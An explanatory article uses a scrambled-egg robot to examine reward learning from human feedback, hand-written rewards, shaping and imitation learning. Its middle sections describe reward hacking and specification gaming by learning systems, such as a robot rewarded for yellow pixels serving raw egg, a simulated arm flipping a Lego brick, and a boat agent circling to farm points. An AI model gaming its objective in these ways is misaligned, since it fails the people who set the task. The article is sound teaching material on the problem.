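# Learning rewards from human feedback when the goal is hard to specify: the scrambled-egg robot and the limits of demonstrations

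## What is the problem with rewarding a robot for scrambling an egg?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A learning algorithm then adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. By 2017 this method had produced programs that beat champions at Go and learned dozens of Atari video games. Games suit the method well because they come with a score. Household jobs have no built-in score, so somebody has to supply the reward, and for many ordinary tasks nobody knows how to compute it.

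Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the example of a robot scrambling an egg to explain this difficulty and argue for a way round it. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed that people watch short clips of the robot's behaviour and pick the better ones, and that the system learn its reward from those choices. The approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is now a usual step in training chatbots. The egg was only an illustration, and the experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Still, a real stove is a good place to check each step of their argument.

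### A robot at the stove

In *Realtime Motion Generation with Active Perception Using Attention Mechanism for Cooking Robot*, Saito, Hiramoto and colleagues (2023) had a humanoid robot, Dry-AIREC, scramble eggs over an induction cooker in a home kitchen. The robot learned by copying a person who steered it by remote control, so its training used no reward. Still, its sensor and joint readings are a fair example of the data from which a reward for scrambling eggs would have to be computed.

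Every 0.4 seconds the robot recorded a camera image of the whole scene, a close crop of the pan, the pressure at four points on the hand, and the angle and twisting force (torque) at each of the right arm's seven joints. A neural network compressed the two images into 50 numbers, which brought the total to 68. These 68 numbers are the observation, which is everything the controlling program receives about the world at that moment. The action is what the program sends back, in this case the seven joint angles to which the arm should move next.

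A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The egg is slightly different each time, so the robot needs a policy that responds to what is in the pan rather than a fixed routine. When Saito and colleagues had the robot replay a motion from its training recordings, some of the egg burned while other parts stayed raw.

Cooking took an average of 182 seconds with the cooker at 190 °C and 248 seconds at 180 °C, so a complete run contains about 455 or 620 observations, each paired with the action that followed. This sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory, and a segment of it lasting a second or two is called a clip.

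To make this a reinforcement learning problem, a designer has to add a reward function, *r*, which takes an observation *o* and an action *a* and returns a single number. The score of a whole run of *n* steps is the sum:

total reward = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₙ, aₙ)

Many algorithms shrink the later terms a little, so that earlier rewards count for more. With or without this discount, training repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the sum. The designer's preferences about softness and colour affect the robot only through *r*.

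The designer could reward the robot only once, when the egg is on the plate, and set the reward to zero at every other step. This makes the sum of rewards simpler, but the designer still has to solve the hard part, which is judging the egg from the final sensor readings.

### The argument of 2017

Christiano and colleagues say it is not clear how to construct a suitable reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, given that the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors. Most of the difficulty comes from this requirement. Anyone who eats eggs can describe good ones as soft, moist, cooked through and not brown. But the inputs to *r* are pixels, pressures, torques and angles, so somebody has to write down which combinations of these amount to moist egg, including when the robot's own arm hides the pan from its camera. Dry-AIREC had a small version of this problem. Two of its four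 failures in the main test came with seaweed in the mixture, and Saito and colleagues blame the image network, which had trouble telling the dark seaweed from the black pot. A reward that relied on the same images would have had the same trouble.

Saito and colleagues' written standard for success was that no lump of egg could be larger than 15 cm and nothing could be burned or raw. The robot met it in 36 of 40 trials. But the standard is a checklist for a person looking into the pan, and nobody has translated it into a formula over 68 numbers. It is also loose, because 15 cm is a large lump and a dish could pass all three tests and still be poor.

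Machines can now do some of the visual checking. In *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition* (2024), a robot cooked eggs from a written recipe and used a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, to judge from the camera whether they were done. In the reported run, the check ended immediately because the pan was already hot when the eggs went in and the robot then needed time to put the bowl down. This check is useful, but it gives only a yes or no on one property of the egg, which is well short of a reward for good scrambled eggs. The model learned to make this judgment from data rather than from a handwritten formula, which is closer to what Christiano and colleagues recommend than to what they reject.

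Christiano and colleagues argue that rewarding a simple approximation of the goal will often lead to behaviour that scores well without satisfying the people who wrote the reward. This failure is called reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for yellow pixels and penalised for brown ones could avoid the penalty by never heating the pan. Christiano and colleagues see the same difficulty behind the larger worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from what people value.

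One could also skip the formula and show the robot what to do. Imitation learning copies the demonstrator's behaviour directly, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing and then trains the robot on it. Christiano and colleagues don't object to either method where good demonstrations exist, but they say neither is directly applicable to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many degrees of freedom and a very non-human shape.

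Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which a body can move. A hinged door has one. Dry-AIREC's right arm has seven, one for each joint, about as many as a human arm without the fingers. The operator who recorded the demonstrations chose among nine positions in the pot and some flipping motions prepared in advance, rather than setting seven angles by hand. Christiano and colleagues built on earlier work that dealt with four degrees of freedom, while their own simulated tasks involved dozens. Differences in body shape also cause trouble, since a person can't physically show a four-legged robot how to gallop. Robot builders still struggle with this problem, which Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) calls the "embodiment gap". Its examples are a human hand, a seven-joint industrial arm and a four-legged robot, which are too different for movements to carry over easily.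 Skild AI, a robotics company, also sells a remedy, and reports that its model learns new skills from video plus less than an hour of robot data.

The egg in the 2017 passage supports the claim that nobody can write the reward down, but not the claim that nobody can demonstrate the task. People scramble eggs every morning, and 32 recorded demonstrations were enough to train Dry-AIREC. For the second claim, Christiano and colleagues need their other example, the oddly shaped robot.

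A person could replace the formula and give the reward after each step or each pan of egg. In principle this would be ordinary reinforcement learning, but it would take too much of the person's time. Christiano and colleagues had in mind systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At Dry-AIREC's pace, a thousand hours comes to nine million steps, or between 14,500 and 19,800 pans of egg, and a person would have to judge every step or every pan. The researchers conclude that the amount of feedback has to fall by several orders of magnitude.

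In their solution, people judge a small sample of the robot's behaviour, a neural network (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and the network then scores everything else. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, estimate that a person has to review only about 0.1% of what the agent does. They also point out that the design separates learning the goal from learning how to achieve it. People give feedback to teach the goal, while the robot does its long, repetitive practice supervised only by the reward model.

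Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for such a method:

1. It should work on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it.
2. People who are not experts should be able to teach the system.
3. It should scale to large problems.
4. It should need little feedback.

The second requirement rules out hand-written rewards, because writing one takes knowledge of what each sensor reading means and how a learning algorithm might exploit the result. It also rules out demonstrations, because steering a robot arm well takes practice. Choosing the better of two video clips requires neither that knowledge nor that practice. The third and fourth requirements are hard to meet together, because a larger problem usually needs more experience, and people must then review a smaller share of it. The version that Christiano and colleagues published in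 that year's NIPS proceedings omits the numbered list but keeps the egg example.

### Specifying, producing and recognising

The argument depends on three abilities that are easy to confuse. Specifying a good result means stating what counts as one in terms a computer can evaluate. Producing one means doing the task or steering the robot through it. Recognising one means seeing an attempt and telling whether it is good, or at least better than another. A person must be able to specify a good result to write a reward by hand, and to produce one to give a demonstration, but only needs to recognise one to give feedback.

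A win at Go is easy to specify but very hard to achieve against a strong opponent. Plenty of people can scramble eggs, but none of them can write the sensor formula. This is true of skills in general. Most cyclists, for example, don't know how they keep their balance.

The backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught to a simulated one-legged robot suits the 2017 argument best. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and no human has that robot's body to demonstrate with. The researchers did manage to write a backflip reward by hand, but it took them two hours, and by their own account the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one trained from feedback.

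When people can only recognise success at a task, they have to judge the agent's behaviour in testing as well as in training. In a game, researchers can hide the score while the agent learns, then use it to measure how well the agent plays. Scrambling an egg has no such score. For tasks like this, Christiano and colleagues start from a goal in plain language and ask a person how well the agent's behaviour fulfils it. A mistake in that person's judgement could therefore go unnoticed in both training and testing.

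The quality of that judgement depends on what the person can observe. Saito and colleagues asked people to rank three plates of scrambled egg: one cooked by a person, one by the trained robot, and one by the robot replaying a recorded motion. First place earned three points, second two and third one. Twenty-five people who saw only photographs gave the plates 62, 63 and 25 points, respectively. Twelve people who tasted the real dishes gave them 27, 21 and 24. The replayed-motion plate, which scored far lower than the others on looks, slightly beat the trained robot's on taste. Saito and colleagues attribute this to differences in how firm people like their eggs, and twelve tasters are too few to settle much. Still, a reward model trained on people's reactions to the photographs would have learned the ranking by appearance and had no information about taste.

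Preference also raises the question of whose judgement the reward should follow. In The Spoon's *Robot learns to cook omelets to your liking*, University of Cambridge researchers had their robot adjust its cooking to how the eater likes eggs. Christiano and colleagues write mostly of "the human", although several contractors supplied the judgements in many of their experiments. They mention inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason why real feedback sometimes did worse than simulated feedback on the Atari games. The contractors had written instructions about what counted as good play, but two people who disagree about how runny an egg should be have no such instructions. A single reward model trained on both people's answers has to fit them with one function.

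## Why can't an engineer just write the reward down?

An engineer can write a reward for scrambled eggs in a few minutes. The difficulty appears when a learning algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. Take an invented reward, with invented numbers. A camera looks straight down into the pan. When the robot stops, a program counts the pixels inside the rim that are pale yellow, the colour of good scrambled egg, and awards 10 times their share of the pan. It also subtracts 0.01 for every second that has passed, to discourage dawdling:

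reward = 10 × (share of pan pixels that are pale yellow) − 0.01 × (seconds taken)

Properly scrambled egg takes 180 seconds and fills 85% of the picture, because there are gaps and shadows between the curds. It scores 8.5 − 1.8 = 6.7. Raw beaten egg is also pale yellow, and it runs to the edges of the pan, so after 20 seconds it fills 95% of the picture and scores 9.5 − 0.2 = 9.3. A robot trained on this reward would learn to pour in the egg and stop.

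The obvious repair is a thermal camera and a bonus of 5 points if the egg is hot enough to have set. Scrambled egg now scores 11.7 and beats raw egg. Unfortunately, the robot can also leave the egg alone over a gentle heat until it sets in one smooth sheet. This unstirred omelette scores higher still:

| Result | Pale yellow | Time | First reward | With heat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw egg | 95% | 20 s | 9.3 | 9.3 |
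| Scrambled egg | 85% | 180 s | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Unstirred omelette | 95% | 150 s | 8.0 | 13.0 |

Stirring breaks up the sheet of egg and uncovers the pan, so scrambling lowers the score from the colour term. The engineer could add points for moving the spatula, but the robot could earn them by waving it above the omelette.

A reward can be bad for several reasons, which need different fixes. The first egg reward lacks a term. Raw egg scores higher than scrambled egg on both colour and speed, so no positive weights on those two terms could put scrambled egg ahead. The heat bonus supplies the missing term, but its weight must also be large enough. With a bonus of 2 points, scrambled egg would score 8.7 and still lose to raw egg. The bonus has to exceed 2.6 points, which the engineer can work out only after thinking of the raw-egg trick.

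A reward formula is also limited by the robot's sensors, because it can't reward a difference that the observations don't contain. Dry-AIREC's observations don't include temperature, so the heat bonus needs new hardware. Even a thermal camera measures only surface temperature, and neither it nor an ordinary camera detects salt.

Finally, a correct reward can still be useless for learning if the robot almost never earns it. Engineers often respond by adding smaller rewards for partial progress, but these can create new loopholes.

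### Documented cases

The best-known case from robotics comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), which trained a simulated arm to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on another. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The arm flipped the brick over, which also raised its bottom face and was much easier than lifting and placing it.

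Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward didn't require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are obvious once somebody has seen the flipped brick, and both are easy to compute in a simulator, which records the exact position of each brick. The engineer at the stove has no such record for the curds.

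*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts an older example, a thought experiment about a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The owner wants a clean floor, but the designer rewards the robot each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is then to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

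A real learning system found a loop of this kind in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress round it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI had adopted a score that worked well enough for people, who mostly want to win the race.

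Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher testing a learning algorithm may be pleased to see it find an unexpected way to a high score, but someone who wants stacked bricks will not be. They also argue that the problem gets worse as algorithms improve, since a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. With the invented egg reward, a strong learner could discover the gentle heat needed for a pale omelette, while a weak one might never find it and end up cooking tolerable scrambled egg, which is closer to what the engineer wanted.

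The roughly 60 cases that Krakovna and colleagues had collected by 2020 can't show how often hand-written rewards fail, because people write up the failures and rarely mention the rewards that worked the first time.

### Rewards along the way

An engineer could avoid most of these loopholes with a sparse reward, which gives one point for a good plate of scrambled egg and zero for everything else. But the robot would have trouble learning from this reward even if every plate were judged perfectly.

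At the start of training, the robot's movements are close to random. Suppose scrambling an egg takes six stages and an untrained robot gets each right one time in ten. It would complete all six about once in a million attempts. At three minutes an attempt, it would cook for nearly six years before earning its first reward, and every failed egg until then would score the same zero. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) describe this effect in robotics, where the difficulty of finding any reward grows exponentially with the length of the task and the number of dimensions of the robot's actions. They used demonstrations to overcome it in simulated block stacking.

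In Popov and colleagues' experiments, each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and success earned one point. The standard version of their algorithm made no visible progress on stacking in a million steps, even when the brick started in the gripper. When the researchers updated the networks 40 times per step instead of once, the first successful stacking policies appeared after 200,000 steps, so a better algorithm can learn more from the same sparse reward. For the full task, from reaching to stacking, they also added intermediate rewards, and the arm learned it in under 10 million steps.

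Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. Done carelessly, it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a paper of the same name, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track. The rider loses 1 point for every move between places and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so the rider gains a point by going forward and back again. Repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

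The cure is to make going back cost as much as going forward earned. The designer gives every state *s*, meaning every situation the robot can be in, a number Φ(*s*) called its potential, which can be thought of as height on a hill that rises towards the goal. The extra reward for moving from *s* to a new state *s′* is the difference in height:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, the discount factor, is at most 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. On Klassen's track the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. A forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

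The general proof is short. Add up the extra rewards over a run of *n* steps, discounting each one:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹F(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer gives the finishing state a potential of zero, the first term on the right vanishes too. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the policy that was best without it is still best.

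Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result and a converse in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Any other kind of change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The theorem also explains the vacuum cleaner example. If the potential is the amount of clean floor, dumping dirt loses as much reward as cleaning it up gains, so repeating the cycle gains nothing.

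The theorem is of limited help with the egg. The most useful potential would be close to the best total reward still obtainable from each state, so the designer needs a fair idea of how promising a pan of half-cooked egg is. Potential-based shaping also leaves the optimal behavior under the original reward unchanged, so applying it to the first egg reward could help the robot learn sooner to pour in raw egg and stop.

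Robot builders often do without the guarantee of *policy invariance*, despite its appeal in theory. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a humanoid robot learning to run, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping. Those designers presumably watch what the robot does and change the reward when the behavior is silly.

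### How well do experts write rewards?

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design a reward. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had research experience or substantial coursework in reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

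In this small task, an agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

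The task had four cases, and a reward of one point whenever the agent is not hungry, and zero otherwise, was correct for all of them. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward. Yet 97% of the trained participants shaped their rewards, trying 4.1 different versions on average. To check whether the final versions expressed the task, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each and compared its performance with that of the best policy under the correct reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

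The main reason was that participants misunderstood how rewards add up. They tended to rank the four states by how good they seemed, and 83% said something to that effect. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being thirsty but fed, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the agent maximises their sum over time. Under this reward, its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time. Only 30% of the participants remarked on how rewards accumulate. Another participant settled the extreme cases, then said of a remaining number, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

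The invented egg reward, which is given once at the end, could fail in the same way. If the engineer instead gave a reward of 10 times the yellow share every second, the best policy would be to keep the egg raw for the whole run.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fitted rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded an earlier version that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, while the submitted reward scored 1,031. In a larger computer experiment with 5,196 rewards, a good result in one setting predicted little about another. The rankings of the rewards under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation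 of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The participants had an hour with an unfamiliar grid, and a professional robotics team would have more time to notice an agent that never eats. But the participants also had advantages that nobody writing a reward for a scrambled-egg robot has. They worked with four states instead of a stream of images, and they could test their work against an exact measure of success. Booth and colleagues point out that such a measure is already hard to write for many tasks.

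Language models can now do some of the trial and error. In Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model writes candidate rewards as computer code. The system trains a policy on each candidate, and the model revises the code based on the results. This saves tedious work and allows many more attempts than an engineer would have patience for. But the system needs some way to tell which policy did best. A simulator can check whether one brick is on top of another. For scrambled eggs, the system would need either the measure of quality that the engineer lacks or a person to look at the results.

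### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is to assume that engineers will make mistakes and change how the robot interprets the reward function they write. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. That evidence is reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind.

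One example is a robot that crosses a landscape to reach a target. The designer knows about dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

In the simplest version, a reward is a list of weights *w*, one for each type of terrain, and a route's score is the sum of each weight times the number of steps on that terrain. The robot assumes that the designer was more likely to write a reward *w̃* if it leads to good behaviour, by her true weights *w\**, in the training environment:

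P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × true score of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

The number β represents how competent the robot assumes the designer is. The robot applies Bayes' rule to the formula to get the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the set she wrote. The training landscape had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore provides no information about lava, and the robot remains very uncertain about its true weight. It plans cautiously, scoring each step by whichever of a sample of plausible weights rates it worst, and so goes round the lava.

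Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. They did worse when a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains labelled the squares first, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

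A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the robot should ask the designer instead. Their method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and it works only if some weighted sum of the available features comes close to the true reward, which no weighting of pale yellow pixels and seconds would do for the egg.

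Inverse reward design also makes a more basic assumption, that the written reward worked where the designer tested it. Booth and colleagues think their results support this picture, because more of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layout than in the hard one. But 17% failed even in the easy layout. The first egg reward would also fail where it was tested, because every egg starts out raw and the robot would find the pour-and-stop trick in the training kitchen. Inverse reward design is better suited to a case like Dry-AIREC's seaweed. If a designer had tuned a colour reward on plain egg, a robot using this method would have reason to doubt what the reward implied about dark flecks.

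### Hand-written rewards that work on food

Some recent cooking robots do learn from hand-written rewards, and their designers chose tasks where progress is easy to measure. In Luo and Yuan (2026), *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting*, a robot arm learned to slice ten foods, from tofu to sweet potato. At each moment its reward was

reward = −Kₑ × (energy spent sawing + energy spent pressing) + K_z × (distance the knife moved down)

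The energy is force times distance. A wrist sensor measures the force, and the arm's position readings give the distance. The two constants put effort and progress on a similar scale. The real robot needed about ten slices of a food to learn from scratch.

By this measure, the robot outscored three human volunteers on nine of the ten foods. The volunteers cut faster, with no limits on force or speed, and were not trying to save energy. Nobody scored the slices for evenness or damage. Luo and Yuan acknowledge that their reward leaves out cut quality, peak force, squashing of the food, and some kinds of friction in wet or soft foods.

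Luo and Yuan had expected the robot to balance speed and effort. Instead it mostly pressed with the maximum permitted force of 30 newtons, about the weight of three kilograms, and either chopped straight down or sawed at full speed. They blame this partly on noisy data, but also on the reward, because when faster progress outweighs the extra energy, the best policy is to push as hard as allowed. This wasn't quite reward hacking, since the robot did cut the food, and simple fixed motions based on what it learned produced good slices. But the reward didn't directly encourage gentle cutting, so the force limit was protecting soft food such as tomatoes, which Luo and Yuan warn can be damaged by cutting too hard.

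A camera can measure more of what a cook cares about. Mandikal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress*, built a system called SPARTA that divides an image of the food into parts the robot has already changed and parts it has not. On a half-mashed banana, for instance, it separates purée from solid pieces. GPT-4o, a model that handles both images and text, labels patches of the food, and a faster program tracks them between frames. The main part of the reward is then simple arithmetic:

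progress reward = (newly changed area) ÷ (area that was still unchanged)

If half the banana is still solid and one press mashes another tenth of the whole banana, the reward is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The robot gets a further reward once more than 95% of the banana is mashed, and a very small one for varying its actions. Going over the same patch again earns no progress reward, which removes the vacuum cleaner's loophole.

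With this reward, a real robot arm learned without demonstrations to spread in about three hours and to mash or slice in about an hour and a half. In the spreading task, it covered 61% of the surface with the food used in training. A robot that received only a yes or no from GPT-4o at the end covered 14%, less than the 24% from random movements. This comparison shows how much rewarding partial progress can help. Learning may not have been necessary for mashing, though, because a simple rule that steered towards unchanged areas did about as well.

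SPARTA measures how much of the food has visibly changed. It doesn't measure taste, temperature or smell, and the camera captures the food only when the tool is lifted out of the way. Mandikal and colleagues used clay instead of food while training the robot to mash and slice, which is a sensible saving but also indicates what the reward leaves out.

An engineer could adapt the same formula to scrambled eggs by measuring how much of the liquid egg has set. Raw egg would then earn nothing, which would close the first loophole. But the unstirred omelette would get full marks, and so would egg cooked until it was rubbery, because both are fully set. Rewarding soft curds would require the vision model to distinguish them from hard ones, and somebody would have to give it labelled examples of each.

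## Why can't the robot copy a human cook?

A robot often can copy a human cook, as Dry-AIREC did with scrambled eggs. If copying always worked this well, there would be little reason to learn rewards from people's judgements. The 2017 argument for doing so therefore depends on the cases where copying fails.

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as a long list of questions with answers. Each question is an observation *o*, such as the 68 numbers from Dry-AIREC's sensors, and the answer is the action *a* that the demonstrator took next. Training adjusts the policy π to make its answers as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

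loss = average of ‖π(o) − a‖² over all recorded pairs

The double bars stand for distance. With seven joint angles, the squared distance is the sum of seven squared differences. Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to teach a network to label photographs from labelled examples. Dry-AIREC's 32 demonstrations supply roughly 15,000 to 20,000 training pairs. The loss has no term for the egg, and the hope is that the egg will turn out the same if the robot moves as the cook did.

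A robot faces four main obstacles in copying a human cook. The cook's body may not match the robot's, the robot may have more joints than a person can control, small mistakes may grow into large ones, and the robot will rarely cook better than the person it copies.

### Bodies and joints

The loss compares the robot's action with the demonstrator's, so both have to be in the same units. A video of a person scrambling eggs shows hands and a pan, but no joint angles for a seven-jointed arm. The *a* in the formula is missing from the video, so somebody has to translate the human's movements into the robot's, which isn't always possible. *KitchenVLM* (2026) describes a system that turns cooking videos into robot actions, but its experiments used only the 867 videos whose actions the robot's skills covered.

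Teleoperation avoids this problem. The operator steers the robot through a control device while a computer records the robot's own movements, so the recorded actions need no translation from human movements. The remaining difficulty is steering the robot with only two hands.

*Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) describes a wheeled robot that needs 16 numbers at every step: 12 for the arm joints, two for the grippers and two for the speed and turning of the base. The operator moves a pair of "leader" arms, which the robot's arms follow, and pulls the base along with a tether at the waist. Eight computer science students who had never used the system tried two tasks five times each. By the fifth attempt, their average time had fallen from 46 seconds to 28 for wiping up spilled wine and from 75 seconds to 36 for putting a pot in a cabinet, close to an expert's speed. The system cost $32,000,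 while some earlier two-armed mobile robots cost over $200,000.

Teleoperation largely removes the first two obstacles for a two-armed robot at a stove, because the operator also has two arms. Nobody has a natural way to steer the one-legged backflipping robot, so the 2017 argument still holds for robots with bodies like that.

### How small mistakes grow

The loss measures the policy only in situations the demonstrator encountered. Once the robot acts for itself, its own actions determine what it observes next. A slightly wrong push of the spatula leaves the egg in a shape that no recording contains, which makes the policy's next action more likely to be wrong too. This process, in which each error makes further errors more likely, is called compounding error.

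Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task lasts *T* steps and each step costs between 0, when all is well, and 1, when things are as bad as they can be. In the situations the demonstrator met, the clone chooses a wrong action with average probability ε. Over a whole run it can expect *T*ε such mistakes. In the worst case the robot never recovers from a mistake, and each remaining step costs 1. There are at most *T* of those, so the total extra cost is at most *T* × *T*ε:

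cost of clone ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε

If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the average one can spoil only half the steps, so the worst case is about half as bad, though it still grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that for some problems the extra error does grow this way.

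With an error rate of 0.001 and 500 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 500² = 250, half the maximum cost of the run, so a clone that is right 99.9% of the time could still do very badly.

A robot is unlikely to complete a long task without a mistake. Three minutes of cooking at ten decisions a second comes to 1,800 decisions. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting them all right is 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 17%. A cooking robot therefore has to recover from mistakes, but a skilled cook makes few, so the demonstrations contain few examples of recovery.

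### Letting the expert correct the robot

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It goes as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything so far, and repeat from step 2.

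The training data now includes the learner's own mishaps. Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it gets into itself:

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + uTε

*u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake in a single step, *u* is 1, and the bound for the same 500 steps is 0.5, compared with 250 for plain cloning. Both figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because an error rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach in messy situations than in those an expert normally encounters.

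The value of *u* depends on the task. An expert can bring a stray spatula back in a step or two, but can't fix a burnt egg. When mistakes are irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, the cloned driver kept falling off no matter how many laps the human expert recorded. The laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get away from one. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert then supplied the correct action for those situations, and the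 policies learned to jump.

Using DAgger for eggs would be laborious. The expert would have to specify seven joint angles for every moment of the robot's cooking, or keep taking over the controls. An early policy would also make its mistakes over a hot pan, although DAgger lets the expert steer part of the time. DAgger is a form of human feedback, but the expert has to supply the right action, not just recognise a good result.

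### When no action is exactly right

Ross and Bagnell count each action as right or wrong, which suits a game with four buttons. Joint angles are continuous, so a learned policy will nearly always be off by some fraction of a degree. If each deviation counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyzes the effects such small deviations can have.

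Simchowitz and colleagues study a setting in which the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action. The learning algorithm receives *n* recordings, each *H* steps long, of an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. The algorithm isn't given the function, and must learn from the recordings alone, without practice or further input from the expert. They compare two errors. The training error is the distance between the learned policy's actions and the expert's along the expert's own path. The execution error is the extra cost when the policy runs by itself.

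They chose assumptions that make the problem look easy. The system and the expert's policy are both smooth, so small changes have small and gradual effects. The system is also stable in a strong sense. If two runs start a distance *d* apart and receive the same actions, then after *t* steps they are at most

C × ρᵗ × d

apart, where *C* is a constant and ρ is less than 1. With *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a gap of one centimetre shrinks to about a third of a centimetre in ten steps. The effect of a disturbed action fades in the same way. All this holds with the expert in control, and also when the actions take no account of the state.

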